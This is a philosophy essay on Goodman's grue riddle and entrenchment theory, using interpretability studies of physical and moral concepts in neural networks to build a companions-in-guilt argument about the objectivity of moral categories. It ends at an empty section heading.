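# Goodman's entrenchment theory and the objectivity of learned moral concepts: a companions-in-guilt argument

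## Grue, learned concepts and two senses of objectivity

Induction is reasoning from examined cases to unexamined ones, as when a geologist who has seen many green emeralds expects the next one to be green. In his 1955 book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the "new riddle of induction", a puzzle that uses an invented colour word, "grue". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), the puzzle shows that learning by induction requires a distinction between projectible and non-projectible predicates. A predicate is a word or phrase that applies to some things and not to others, such as "green" or "cruel". A projectible predicate is one that is fit to carry over from examined cases to unexamined ones.

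Goodman distinguished "green" from "grue" by entrenchment, which is roughly the record a predicate has built up through past use. People who doubt that morality is objective often complain that moral concepts only reflect human habits. If the concepts of physics also owe their standing to habit, a defender of morality can reply that the complaint applies to physics too. Philosophers call this a companions-in-guilt argument. The same reply can be made about neural networks, because they learn both physical and moral concepts by training on a finite set of examples.

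### The emerald case

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that past regularities do not by themselves justify predictions about the future. Goodman's riddle remains even for someone who accepts this. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, stresses that the new riddle is a different problem from our inability to justify expectations about the future, which we might well have to accept. Hilary Putnam made a similar distinction in the foreword to the 1983 edition of Goodman's book, where he explained that Goodman asks for an account of what counts as a good induction, not a guarantee that induction will succeed.

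Speaks (2006) explains in *Goodman's new riddle of induction* that Goodman modelled the justification of induction on that of deduction. A deduction is justified if it conforms to the rules of logic, and the rules are justified because they codify the deductions that people accept. Induction should work the same way, except that nobody has written down its rules. An obvious first rule is that instances support a generalization, so a thousand green emeralds support "all emeralds are green".

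Goodman broke the rule with a definition. Choose a time *t*, say midnight tonight.

- A thing is **grue** if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue.
- A thing is **bleen** if someone examines it before *t* and it is blue, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is green.

The geologist examined all thousand green emeralds before midnight, so they are also all grue. By the rule about instances, they support "all emeralds are grue" just as well as they support "all emeralds are green". Tomorrow a miner digs up a new emerald. It will be green if all emeralds are green, but blue if all emeralds are grue, because a grue stone that nobody examined before midnight must be blue. The same thousand stones support both predictions, which Speaks rightly calls absurd. Either the ordinary argument about green emeralds is also flawed, or "green"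 and "grue" differ in some relevant way.

The grue hypothesis is a claim about which stones have which colour, and every observation so far is consistent with it. It does not require any stone to change colour at midnight. Scorzato points out that a real solution has to cover more than grue, since anyone can construct other predicates in the same way.

### Why green has no formal advantage

Most people's first reaction is that "grue" is a cheat. It is two predicates glued together with an "or", while "green" is simple. Goodman's answer was that this depends on the words one starts from. The four possible cases look like this:

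| | Examined before *t* | Not examined before *t* |
|---|---|---|
| **Green thing** | green and grue | green and bleen |
| **Blue thing** | blue and bleen | blue and grue |

People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words might have to learn "green" from a dictionary. It would define a thing as green if it is grue and someone examines it before *t*, or if it is bleen and nobody examines it before *t*. For them, "green" is the disjunctive predicate, and its definition mentions a date. Each pair of words can be defined from the other in the same way, so we cannot tell from the form of the definitions which pair is artificial.

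A ban on predicates that mention times fails for the same reason. Speaks distinguishes two readings of the ban. If it excludes words that themselves contain a reference to a time, it doesn't exclude "grue", which is a single word and contains none. If it excludes words that one can analyse into others that refer to a time, it excludes every predicate, including "green".

Being detectable without a clock does not set green apart from grue, because an instrument could detect grue that way too. A person using only their senses can see that a stone is green without knowing the time, but apparently cannot see that it is grue without checking a clock. Putnam's foreword describes a hypothetical device that flashes a red light if it scans something green before *t*, or something blue after *t*. A user who has lost track of time can point it at a newly dug stone and learn whether the stone is grue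 by seeing whether the light flashes.

One can fairly object that the device must have a clock inside. This objection concerns how the device works rather than how anyone defined a word, and it leads to the most serious doubt about the symmetry. Norton (2006), in *How the formal equivalence of grue and green defeats what is new*, points out that Goodman's case needs the symmetry to be perfect, so that any evidence for the ordinary continuation favours the grue one equally. Perfect symmetry would require rewriting all of science in grue-like terms, including the descriptions of clocks and detectors. But physicists routinely treat perfectly symmetrical descriptions, such as those from two frames of reference in relativity, as two ways of stating the same facts. If the ordinary and grue-like descriptions are treated this way, there may be no real disagreement about the next emerald. If any part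 of science is not rewritten, some physical fact will break the symmetry, and an account of induction may use that fact.

Norton's objection limits what the symmetry can prove, but an answer based only on the form of the definitions, or only on the number of positive instances, still fails. Goodman had ruled out both kinds of answer before he turned to the record of past use.

### Learned concepts in neural networks

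A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values. Training adjusts those values until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. To process an input, the trained network computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. Here, a learned concept is a pattern in those activations that sorts inputs and guides the network's output on new ones.

Researchers usually look for such patterns as directions. They treat a list of two thousand activations as a point in a space of two thousand dimensions, and check whether inputs that share some feature lie further along one line through that space. The assumption that concepts take this form is called the linear representation hypothesis. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, adopts it in order to measure the angles between moral concepts. One common test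 for a direction is a linear probe, a simple statistical model used to predict the feature from the activations. Another is steering, in which the researcher pushes the activations along the direction and checks whether the output changes as expected.

Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, applied both tests to physical quantities in three video generators. They used a physics simulator to render balls rolling, colliding and flying, with 200 videos for each scenario, so they knew the true speed, momentum and gravity in every clip. Then they trained probes to recover those values. A single picture doesn't reveal gravity. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average, probes for gravity scored between 0.07 and 0.12 on one frame of the compressed video and between 0.41 and 0.81 on the matching activations, because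 the networks had combined information across frames.

To test steering, Kneifl and colleagues took runs in which the ball would have rolled left and pushed the activations towards "right". In all three models, this reversed the ball's direction more often than a text prompt asking for rightward motion, which worked in 30 percent of runs for one model and at most 4 percent for the others. Pushing towards "left" reversed none. Rolling direction therefore meets both halves of the definition of a learned concept. Speed and gravity meet only the first half so far, because the team could read them but found no usable way to steer them. The probes recover physical states, such as how fast a ball moves, but don't show whether the network follows the laws that connect those states.

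The moral counterpart comes from Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They studied 14 language models using Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into categories such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they fed the models about 200 short scenarios, averaged the activations, and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios. The result is a direction for that concern. They then ran the models on Reddit posts that human readers had labelled by moral concern, and found that posts about a given concern tended to lie further along the matching direction. This held for all five concerns in all seven models that had only learned to predict text, without later training on how to behave. The separation was sometimes slight, with a lower bound of 0.55 on a measure where 0.5 is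 chance.

The steering results are stronger. Yu and colleagues pushed activations along each direction while the models answered a standard moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the push. Pushing backwards lowered the score. So care is a learned concept in these networks in the same sense that rolling direction is in the video generators.

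In both experiments the researchers supplied the category, taking "speed" from the simulator and "care" from the psychologists. A probe finds only what it is trained to find, so its success does not show that the network's own categories match ours on every input, least of all on inputs unlike those in the test.

### Why training data leave the choice open

A network faces a version of the geologist's problem, and the version is simple enough to count. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, who name Goodman's riddle among the ancestors of their result, give a small example. A learner must guess a function that assigns to each whole number from 0 to 18 another number in that range. It has seen three values: 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8, and 11 goes to 11. The natural guess is

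f₁(x) = x.

But another function fits as well, if the arithmetic wraps round at 19 the way hours wrap round on a clock:

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11).

The added product is zero only at the three observed points. For the unseen input 0, f₁ gives 0 and f₂ gives 9. In total, 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the three observations, and equal numbers of them give each of the nineteen possible answers for 0.

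In this setting, f₁ and f₂ each belong to a family of 361 functions, so family size gives no reason to prefer f₁. A small family is less likely to fit three points by luck, but this applies equally to the straight lines, which include f₁, and to the functions of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, which include f₂. The second family looks contrived, and Ebtekar and colleagues did contrive it, but they ask what makes it look that way to a reader who does not already favour straight lines. Without that prior preference, the situation is, in their words, "formally symmetric", as Goodman found with green and grue.

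Machine learning researchers call the missing ingredient an inductive bias. In an early statement of the idea, Tom Mitchell (1980) defined a bias as any basis for preferring one generalization to another apart from consistency with the training examples. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) notes how closely his reasoning parallels Goodman's. Past experience cannot supply the first such bias. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the same count applies to a learner who has met many earlier functions and must guess the next one. They propose favouring short programs, where "short" is relative to the information the learner already has. They give reasons for this bias, and they are clear that it comes from outside the data.

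Real networks diverge in this way. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small networks to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fitted all million training examples. One accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets; the other also requires the brackets to nest properly. Every network reached at least 99 percent accuracy on new strings like those in training. Li and colleagues then tested the networks on strings that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but did not nest properly, which only the first rule accepts. Some networks accepted nearly all of these strings, others rejected most, and a few used a cruder rule about the first bracket. The number of layers, a training setting that penalises large values, and the random seed all influenced which rule a network followed.

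Neither bracket rule is as strange as "grue", so the experiment shows only that good performance on the training data is compatible with different continuations. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, connects Goodman's riddle to stranger cases, in which deep networks detect features that humans find incomprehensible. These cases raise the question of whether such features should be projected at all.

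### Objectivity of truth and objectivity of category

Whether any of this threatens objectivity depends on what the word means. Dasgupta (2025), in *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)*, distinguishes two things that ordinary talk runs together. A judgment has objectivity of truth if its truth does not depend on anyone's point of view. "Asparagus is tasty" plausibly lacks it, since the answer varies with the eater. A judgment has objectivity of category if the world, and not the people judging, marks out the classification it uses. (Dasgupta's own terms are "alethic" and "conceptual" objectivity.)

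In football, the judgement "The striker is off-side" has objectivity of truth but lacks objectivity of category. Roughly, a striker is off-side if she is closer to the opponents' goal than their second-last player at the moment of the pass. Whether she is off-side depends on the players' positions, not on anyone's tastes, and the referee can get it wrong. But people invented the category because they liked the game it produced. The rules of 1866 used the third-last opponent, and no fact independent of human beings makes the modern rule the correct one.

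"Electrons are negatively charged" seems objective in both senses. Its truth depends on electrons, and "electron" seems to name a category that existed before anyone drew it. But Dasgupta notes that, on a generous view of properties, there is a property for every collection of things, however odd, so being off-side existed all along too. The contrast has to be that something independent of us makes "electron" the right concept to use, while nothing independent of us does this for "off-side". Some philosophers explain this by natural properties, which mark real divisions in the world whatever anyone's interests are. Dasgupta argues that the notion of a right concept is irreducibly normative.

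The problem with grue is one of category. Dasgupta imagines geologists who sort stones into "gremeralds", which are emeralds if first observed before 2050 and sapphires otherwise. If the date in "grue" is also 2050, their report that all gremeralds are grue is true, but it uses the wrong concepts. "No emerald is green", by contrast, uses the right concepts but is false.

Moral judgments are open to both doubts. On a simple expressivist view, which Dasgupta uses as an illustration, "charity is good" expresses the speaker's approval, so its accuracy depends on the speaker. Someone could reject that view, hold that facts about suffering determine whether an act is cruel, and still wonder whether "cruel" is a category like "electron" or one like "off-side".

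If "green" and "speed" are fit for projection only because of how people or networks have used them, they seem to have no better standing than "cruel" and "care". Does that make learned moral concepts as objective as physical ones, or physical concepts less objective than we thought, and in which of the two senses?

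## How Goodman's entrenchment rules choose between predicates

Goodman answered the riddle in the fourth and last chapter of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. Earlier writers had tried to assess a prediction by looking only at the evidence and the hypothesis. Goodman thought they were ignoring the long history of past predictions and the words used to make them, which everyone who makes a prediction already has. His procedure uses that history to sort hypotheses. The rules below follow the third edition of 1973, in which Goodman simplified the original set.

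### The record and the filters

In Goodman's sense, people project a hypothesis when they adopt it after examining some of its cases but before examining the rest. Only actual adoptions count. Anyone who looked at a green emerald could have concluded that emeralds are grue, but nobody did. People have therefore projected "green" a great many times and "grue" essentially never, which is an ordinary historical difference between two otherwise symmetrical words.

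The hypotheses Goodman wants to sort have the form "All A are B". A hypothesis has to pass three tests before its predicates matter at all:

- **Supported:** someone has examined at least one A and found it to be B.
- **Unviolated:** nobody has found an A that is not B.
- **Unexhausted:** some A's remain unexamined.

A violated hypothesis is false, and an exhausted one makes no prediction, because people have already checked all its instances. A hypothesis can pass these tests at one time and fail them later, if someone finds a counterexample.

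### Why the class matters and not the word

Hypotheses that pass all three tests can still contradict each other, so Goodman next considers their predicates. A predicate's entrenchment is the standing it has gained from past projections of it and of every other predicate that applies to exactly the same things. In his words, "not the word itself but the class it selects is what becomes entrenched".

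Entrenchment belongs to the class of things a predicate applies to, so French speakers who predict that the next emerald will be *verte* add to the entrenchment of "green". A new word coined for exactly the green things is as entrenched as "green" from the start. Pronouncing "grue" as "green" would not give the grue hypothesis a history, because the class of grue things would have been used in no more past predictions than before.

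Entrenchment also differs from familiarity. For Goodman, a word that people use every day can be poorly entrenched if they rarely use it to generalize. People say "on a Tuesday" constantly, but few have ever concluded from a run of wet Tuesdays that all Tuesdays are wet. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, doubts that this distinction matters much. Goodman admitted that the line between projective and other uses was inexact, and in a 1960 reply to critics he wrote as if entrenchment were just habitual use. But the official theory counts only projections, and the two measures could differ greatly for a word that people mostly apply to cases they have already examined.

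### Conflict, overriding and the three verdicts

Two hypotheses conflict, roughly, if their claims about some case cannot both be true. To compare the entrenchment of "All A are B" and "All C are D", one compares A with C and B with D. The first hypothesis is better entrenched if one of its predicates is clearly better entrenched than its counterpart and the other is at least as well entrenched as its own. If one is better entrenched and the other is less so, the hypotheses are not ranked.

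A hypothesis **overrides** a conflicting one if it is better entrenched and does not conflict with a third that is better entrenched still. The last condition stops a bad hypothesis from eliminating a good one. Suppose a small sect has been projecting "grue" for years, and a physicist coins a new term for things that reflect more green light than blue. The physicist's hypothesis that all emeralds have this property conflicts with the sect's hypothesis that all emeralds are grue, and "grue" has the longer record of projection. But "All emeralds are grue" also conflicts with "All emeralds are green", which is far better entrenched, so it cannot override the physicist's hypothesis or any other.

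The hypotheses that pass the three tests then fall into three groups:

- A hypothesis is **projectible** if each of its surviving rivals loses to some hypothesis that overrides it.
- It is **unprojectible** if some other hypothesis overrides it.
- It is **nonprojectible** if nothing overrides it but at least one of its rivals is in the same position.

The third verdict, nonprojectible, covers cases in which hypotheses framed in ordinary words conflict. Suppose every white-tailed bird examined so far has a hooked beak, and every bird examined on a certain island has a straight one. A white-tailed bird lives on the island, but nobody has examined it yet. "All white-tailed birds have hooked beaks" and "All birds on the island have straight beaks" conflict over that bird, and their predicates are about equally entrenched, so both hypotheses are nonprojectible until someone examines it. This seems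 right, since a sensible naturalist would not predict either beak shape.

### Green against grue

On the evening before *t*, with a thousand emeralds examined, the procedure runs as follows.

| | "All emeralds are green" | "All emeralds are grue" |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Yes, by a thousand green stones | Yes, by the same stones |
| Unviolated | Yes | Yes |
| Unexhausted | Yes | Yes |
| Prediction for a stone first examined tomorrow | Green | Blue |
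| First predicate | "emerald" | "emerald" (level) |
| Second predicate | "green", with a very long record | "grue", with almost none |
| Verdict | Projectible | Unprojectible |

The two hypotheses tie on their first predicate, so the choice between them depends on the second predicate's record of past projections. Other invented colours lose to green in the same way. A thing is "gred" if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is red. "All emeralds are gred" conflicts with both hypotheses in the table. It ties with the grue hypothesis, but "All emeralds are green" overrides them both.

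The rule also covers contrived words in the subject position. Let an "emeruby" be an emerald that someone examines before *t* or a ruby that nobody examines before *t*. Every emeruby examined so far is green, so "All emerubies are green" passes the three tests. But it implies that rubies not examined before *t* are green, which conflicts with "All rubies are red". "Red" and "green" are about equally entrenched, but "ruby" is much better entrenched than "emeruby", so "All rubies are red" overrides "All emerubies are green".

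### How new predicates gain standing

Goodman wanted his theory to favour older predicates without stopping science from introducing new ones. He mentioned "conducts electricity" and "is radioactive" as predicates that were once new and that no theory should exclude for that reason. His rules count against a new predicate only if a hypothesis that uses it conflicts with a better entrenched one. A predicate has *earned* entrenchment from its own past projections and those of predicates that apply to the same things. A new predicate can also get entrenchment from older predicates, which Goodman called *inherited* entrenchment.

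A predicate inherits entrenchment from its parents. A parent is a predicate that applies to collections, including the collection of everything the child applies to. In Goodman's example, "bagful of marbles" is a parent of "marble in bag B" because the marbles in bag B make up a bagful.

1. Someone has emptied several bags from a stack. Each held marbles of a single colour, though the colour varied from bag to bag. One marble has now come out of another bag in the stack, bag B, and it is red. "All the marbles in bag B are red" passes the three tests.
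2. "Marble in bag B" has earned nothing, since nobody has ever made a prediction about this bag. But people have often generalized about bagfuls of things, so it inherits some entrenchment from "bagful of marbles".
3. This can decide a conflict. Let a "zig" be an arbitrary collection made up of one marble from each of the blue bags and one marble still inside bag B. Every examined marble in the zig is blue, so "All the marbles in the zig are blue" also passes the tests. The two hypotheses disagree about the marble in bag B. "Marble in the zig" has earned nothing either, and no parent of it has a record worth inheriting, so the hypothesis about the bag overrides the hypothesis about the zig.
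4. The emptied bags support a further hypothesis, "Every bagful in this stack is uniform in colour". Goodman called this an *overhypothesis* of the one about bag B, because its two predicates are parents of the other's two. It makes the hypothesis about bag B much more credible than a single red marble could make it alone. If the emptied bags had held mixed colours, one red marble would tell us very little.

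Goodman used overhypotheses to rank projectible hypotheses by degree, and he gave more weight to the more specific overhypotheses. One about the bags of marbles in a particular stack, for example, counts for more than one about bags of marbles in general. Overhypotheses can also account for a contrast he had drawn earlier in the book. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, we expect other pieces to do so, but if one man in a room is a third son, we don't expect the other men there to be. The copper prediction is backed by the well-supported overhypothesis that samples of any one metal are alike in whether they conduct. The matching overhypothesis for third sons would be that the men in any one room are alike in birth order, and almost any roomful of men is a counterexample.

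A new predicate can inherit entrenchment from a parent predicate, and the parent may have inherited its own, but some predicate in the family must have earned entrenchment by being projected. Goodman's collaborator Joseph Ullian imagined that people who speak in terms of grue would sort things by "schmolor" where we sort them by colour. Marbles examined before *t* that match in colour also match in schmolor, so the emptied bags support "Every bagful in this stack is uniform in schmolor" as well as they support the overhypothesis about colour. We prefer the one about colour because people have projected sameness of colour but not sameness of schmolor.

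### Two claims about entrenchment

Goodman made two claims of very different strength about what the record does for a predicate like "green".

The weaker claim is that superior entrenchment indicates which predicates are projectible. In chapter IV Goodman considers the objection that he has the order backwards, since people presumably kept projecting "green" because it was already projectible. He answers that in the cases at issue superior entrenchment is a sufficient indication of projectibility, even if not a necessary one, and that he is not much concerned with which comes first. Someone could accept this and still think that entrenchment isn't what makes "green" projectible, and that "green" was the right word from the start for some independent reason, such as that it marks a real division in nature.

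A few lines later, Goodman says that for our main stock of familiar predicates, people's judgments about what is projectible grew out of their habits of projection, and not the other way round. Taken alone, this describes how we came to hold certain opinions, but he also makes a claim about rightness itself when he adds that "the well entrenched predicates have thereby become the right ones".

Goodman (1984) repeated the stronger claim almost thirty years later. He argues that a category is neither true nor false, but that using a wrong one makes an induction invalid, even if its conclusion is true. A category is right, "very briefly, and oversimply", because it has been adopted in inductive practice, and this adoption results from "inertia modified by invention". Philosophers may argue about why some categories became entrenched and others did not, but for Goodman the answer does not matter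 here. He writes, "Rightness of categorization, in my view, derives from rather than underlies entrenchment."

The two claims differ in what they imply about a community that had always projected "grue" and never "green". On the stronger claim, "grue" would have been the right predicate for them. The weaker claim leaves open which predicate would have been right, since a sign that is reliable here might be misleading there. Only the stronger claim grounds projectibility in use, so an argument that physical concepts owe their standing to past use has to rely on it. A critic can grant that entrenched predicates tend to be the good ones without conceding anything about what makes them good.

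Neither claim implies that entrenched projections will come true. Goodman points out in the later essay that a valid induction can lead from true premises to a false conclusion, so finding a blue emerald tomorrow would not show that today's prediction of green was unreasonable. "Right" here means right to use in induction, which Goodman kept separate from truth.

Near the end of chapter IV, Goodman suggests that a theory of projectibility might separate "genuine" kinds from artificial ones, since "the entrenchment of classes is some measure of their genuineness as kinds". Two things would be more alike the more specific and better entrenched the predicates that apply to both. The phrase "some measure" leaves open whether entrenchment makes a kind genuine or only tracks its genuineness. *Ways of Worldmaking* (1978), which also rejects the idea of a single ready-made world, mostly removes this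 ambiguity. There Goodman prefers to speak of "relevant" kinds, partly because "natural" suggests a priority that he thought they lacked. The kinds he had in mind were habitual or traditional, or devised for a new purpose.

### Goodman's case for the stronger claim

Dorst finds an argument in Goodman's replies to critics for the claim that use makes predicates right. It starts from Goodman's view that a rule of induction, like a rule of deduction, needs no justification beyond codifying accepted practice. Most philosophers want more than that. But even a codification has to be informative, and "the valid inductions are those that use projectible predicates" is not, because we can identify the projectible predicates only by asking which inductions are valid.

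In 1960 Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein proposed a criterion for distinguishing predicates like "green" from predicates like "grue" without referring to their past use. They argued that one picture in a single pigment can represent the colour of all green things at any time, whereas even a grue-speaker needs two pigments to represent grue things, green for the period before the date and blue for afterwards. Goodman replied that a single picture in black and white cross-hatching could represent a grue thing at any time. If Barker and Achinstein reject cross-hatching as nonstandard, they are relying on the accustomed ways of representing colours, which is an indirect appeal to habit, and they might as well appeal to habit directly.

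Dorst shows that the same objection applies to many other proposals. Frank Jackson suggested testing a hypothesis by asking what the examined emeralds would have been like if nobody had examined them before the date. We naturally answer that they would still have been green. But on the standard account of such "what if" claims, the answer depends on which imaginary situation is most similar to the actual one, and a grue-speaker could measure similarity differently. Dorst also considers a plain list of all the projectible predicates, but this works as a criterion only if "green" on the list has its usual meaning, so it again depends on tradition.

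This argument is ingenious, but it doesn't establish the stronger claim. We have to use words in their usual senses to state any criterion. If I say that copper is denser than aluminium, I rely on the usual sense of "denser", but custom doesn't make copper denser. Similarly, Barker and Achinstein need the ordinary meaning of "picture" to state their criterion, but it doesn't follow that the difference they describe consists in our habits. Goodman would probably have rejected this contrast between how we use words and how things are, since he thought we can say nothing about how the world is apart from every way of describing it, but that thesis goes far beyond the entrenchment rules.

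In a 1972 passage that Dorst quotes, Goodman says that a psychological explanation of why people first chose the predicates they did would not conflict with his theory. It would only make those choices less a matter of chance. *Goodman and the Project of a Constructional Definition of “Valid Induction”* defends a similar position. On this reading, Goodman wanted a definition that picks out the valid inductions while preserving as much of inductive practice as possible, and findings about which classes people prefer to project cannot replace entrenchment in that definition.

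But Goodman concedes later in the 1972 passage that any characteristic the projectible predicates share independently of their use would itself provide a definition of projectibility. Explaining the first choices by some regular operation of the mind would require finding such a characteristic. He was confident that none was available, and concluded that we are left with chance and habit. The stronger claim therefore depends on there being no such characteristic. If someone found one, it would provide a rival account of what makes predicates right, and entrenchment might turn out to be only a sign of it.

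### Attempts to break the rules

Other critics asked whether the rules give the right results, setting aside the philosophy behind them. Kahane (1965), in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, offered two kinds of counterexample, and Goodman acknowledged in the 1973 edition that these attacks had helped him improve the theory. Robert Schwartz, Israel Scheffler and Goodman had published the main revision in 1970.

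The longest dispute began in 1974, when Andrzej Zabludowski argued that the rules make hardly anything projectible, because a critic can find equally well entrenched rivals for almost any reasonable hypothesis. For example, suppose that the only seven-gram stones anyone has examined are rubies. "All seven-gram stones are red" is then supported, unviolated and unexhausted. If some unexamined emerald weighs seven grams, this hypothesis conflicts with "All emeralds are green". People have long generalized about weights and colours, so it is hard to see why the green hypothesis should override the red one. If it doesn't, "All emeralds are green" is nonprojectible, like the hypotheses about the island bird. Even if "seven-gram stone" is less well entrenched than "emerald", a critic has thousands of well entrenched predicates to choose from and needs only one such coincidence.

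*An improvement on Zabludowski's critique of Goodman's theory of projection* (1975) took up the attack within a year. Goodman and Ullian published several replies that tried to disqualify the contrived rivals, and Zabludowski was still answering in 1982, in "Revised but Not Secured". Dorst calls the attacks ingenious and the rebuttals equally brilliant. I would not treat the exchange as a refutation, since a theory can survive the repair of a rule, but the repairs create a problem for the stronger claim. Everyone agrees that the hypothesis about seven-gram stones is silly. If Goodman can exclude it only by relying on a prior sense of which groupings are reasonable, then the record of past use is no longer enough by itself to rule it out.

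Dorst adds a puzzle about the theory itself. Goodman's criterion is also a generalization, roughly that hypotheses that win on entrenchment are projectible. A hypothesis is "protoprojectible" if it is projectible and the time is before *t*, or if it is unprojectible and the time is after *t*. Everything that has supported Goodman's criterion so far equally supports the rival claim that the winning hypotheses are protoprojectible. We could reply that "projectible" is the better entrenched word, but that uses Goodman's criterion to defend itself. Dorst does not think this is a serious flaw. Goodman never claimed to justify induction from outside, and a rule of deduction would face a similar circle. But entrenchment still gives no independent reason to keep trusting entrenchment.

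### Can anyone read the record?

All these objections assume that we can find out how entrenched a predicate is. Creath (1978), in *A Query on Entrenchment*, granted that Goodman and his associates had defended the theory well, but saw a neglected obstacle to applying it. The rule about classes certainly creates a difficulty. Biologists often say that all and only creatures with hearts have kidneys. If they are right, "has a heart" and "has a kidney" share one record of projections, but if some undiscovered animal has a heart and no kidney, each predicate has its own. So to add up a predicate's record, we sometimes need to know about unexamined cases, which we can know about only by induction.

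Dorst raises a more general form of this worry. Since entrenchment belongs to classes, we need to know which class people were picking out when they said "green". Everything they applied the word to before *t* was both green and grue, so their past usage fits both classes. Pointing at samples doesn't help, because every sample belongs to both. A verbal explanation doesn't help either, since a listener could understand its words in a grue-like way. Goodman rejected the kind of answer that appeals to human beings being built alike and tending to continue in the same way from a few examples, on the ground that our dispositions would need some distinguishing feature of the class to respond to. Dorst concludes that facts about entrenchment are no more accessible than the facts they were supposed to replace, which are facts about which classes are natural.

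The argument closely resembles a puzzle that Saul Kripke drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein in 1982. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and you now work out that 68 plus 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you always meant "quus", an operation that matches addition for numbers below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All your past sums fit both operations, so the sceptic asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus. Goodman's riddle is about prediction rather than meaning, but Dorst argues that Goodman's way of dismissing other criteria leads straight to Kripke's puzzle.

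Dorst considers several replies Goodman could make. Goodman could say that every explanation has to take something as clear, and that what our neighbours mean by "green" is clear enough. Dorst finds it suspicious to draw the line there. We extend a regularity beyond the instances we have seen in both cases, so it is odd to treat how other speakers use "green" as known but the colour of unseen emeralds as doubtful. Goodman could also retreat to each person's own record, since surely I know which class I have been using. But he would still have to explain what made my past uses of "green" uses of the one class and not the other.

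I think Dorst overstates one step. He argues that if no feature distinguishes green from grue, there are not two predicates for entrenchment to choose between. But two classes differ if something belongs to only one of them, and an unexamined green emerald is green but not grue. Goodman never needed to deny this. He denied that any independent feature marks out the projectible classes in general. Dorst himself suspects that reinterpreting every proposed difference would show that any two objects share all their features, which is absurd. He also considers whether green and grue might differ in a way that nobody can put into words.

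The question about use remains after this correction. Something has to make it true that past speakers were projecting the class of green things, and their applications of the word are not enough. The obvious candidates are features of the speakers, such as how their eyes and brains respond to light, or features of the things they were talking about. If Goodman accepts either, use no longer fully explains why "green" has the record it has. He could still hold that the record, once it exists, is what makes the predicate right. But he would then have to explain why whatever tied the word to green things isn't itself a reason to prefer "green" when we make predictions about the next emerald.

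## The parity argument and its two possible conclusions

A defender of morality can use Goodman's stronger claim, that past projection makes a predicate right, to build a companions-in-guilt argument with physics as the companion. Philosophers have studied such arguments for decades, mostly with a companion other than physics, and the weaknesses they found apply here too.

### Reasons to act and reasons to believe

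The phrase "companions in guilt" comes from J. L. Mackie's 1977 book *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong*. Mackie defended the moral error theory, the view that people try to state facts when they make moral judgments, but there are no such facts. He suggested that his opponents' best reply was to find another area of thought with the same features that supposedly discredit morality. Cowie and Rowland give a toy example in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on these arguments. Someone argues that there are no moral facts because people disagree so stubbornly about morality. But people also disagree stubbornly about the age of the Earth, which scientists put at about 4.5 billion years and young-Earth creationists at about 6,000. Neither side concludes that the Earth has no age, so stubborn disagreement can't be enough to show that there are no facts.

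In the standard case, the companion is our reasons for believing things. Cowie (2015), in *Good News for Moral Error Theorists*, describes someone who sees a stranger commit an act of gratuitous cruelty and judges that he ought not to. The onlooker assumes that the stranger has a reason to stop even if he wants to carry on and local custom allows it. Philosophers call this a categorical reason. Error theorists deny that such reasons exist, because they think a reason needs some desire or convention to explain it. But reasons for belief look categorical too. If the departure board shows a train at 8:25, a traveller seems to have a reason to believe that it leaves then, whether or not she wants to believe it. The defender of morality can therefore argue:

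1. If there are no categorical reasons at all, there are no categorical reasons to believe anything.
2. There are some categorical reasons to believe things.
3. So there are categorical reasons, and the error theorist's argument fails.

Terence Cuneo developed the best-known version of the parity argument in *The Normative Web* (2007). He pointed out that if there were no reasons for belief, there would be no reason to believe the error theory either.

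Cowie's survey *Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics* (2018) proposes two tests for any argument of this kind. Companionship requires that the area compared with morality really share the feature that was supposed to discredit morality. Costliness is how bad it would be to give up that other area. Reasons for belief do fairly well on both tests, and giving them up might mean giving up the sciences too. Judgments about what is good for a person do worse on costliness, because someone who already denies that torture is wrong may also be willing to deny that anything is ever good for anyone.

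### Entailment and analogy

Lillehammer's *Companions in guilt* separates arguments by entailment from arguments by analogy. In an argument by entailment, some ethical claims follow from claims that are much less in doubt. Hilary Putnam, for example, argued that notions such as truth and reason commit us to views about what is objectively good. In an argument by analogy, ethics and its companion only share a feature. Lillehammer's encyclopedia entry *Companions in Guilt Strategy* notes that entailments are hard to establish and may not cover the claims sceptics care about, such as those about rights and obligations. Everything resembles everything else in some respect, so analogies are easy to find and most of them prove nothing.

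Lillehammer uses an invented animal, the "gird", to show how analogies go wrong. A gird is a silvery bird with gills that weighs about 500 grams. Suppose you doubt that girds exist.

- I could point out that many vegetables weigh 500 grams, but the weight is incidental.
- I could point out that many fish are silvery, but nobody thought the colour was a problem.
- I could point out that fish have gills. Gills were indeed the problem, but they are a problem only for an animal that spends its life in the air.

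The comparison between "green" and "cruel" is an analogy, because people's past projection of "green" implies nothing about cruelty. It is most likely to fail in the way the comparison of gills does. Dependence on past use might be harmless in physics, where something else constrains the categories, but damaging in ethics, where nothing else does.

### Cowie's dilemma

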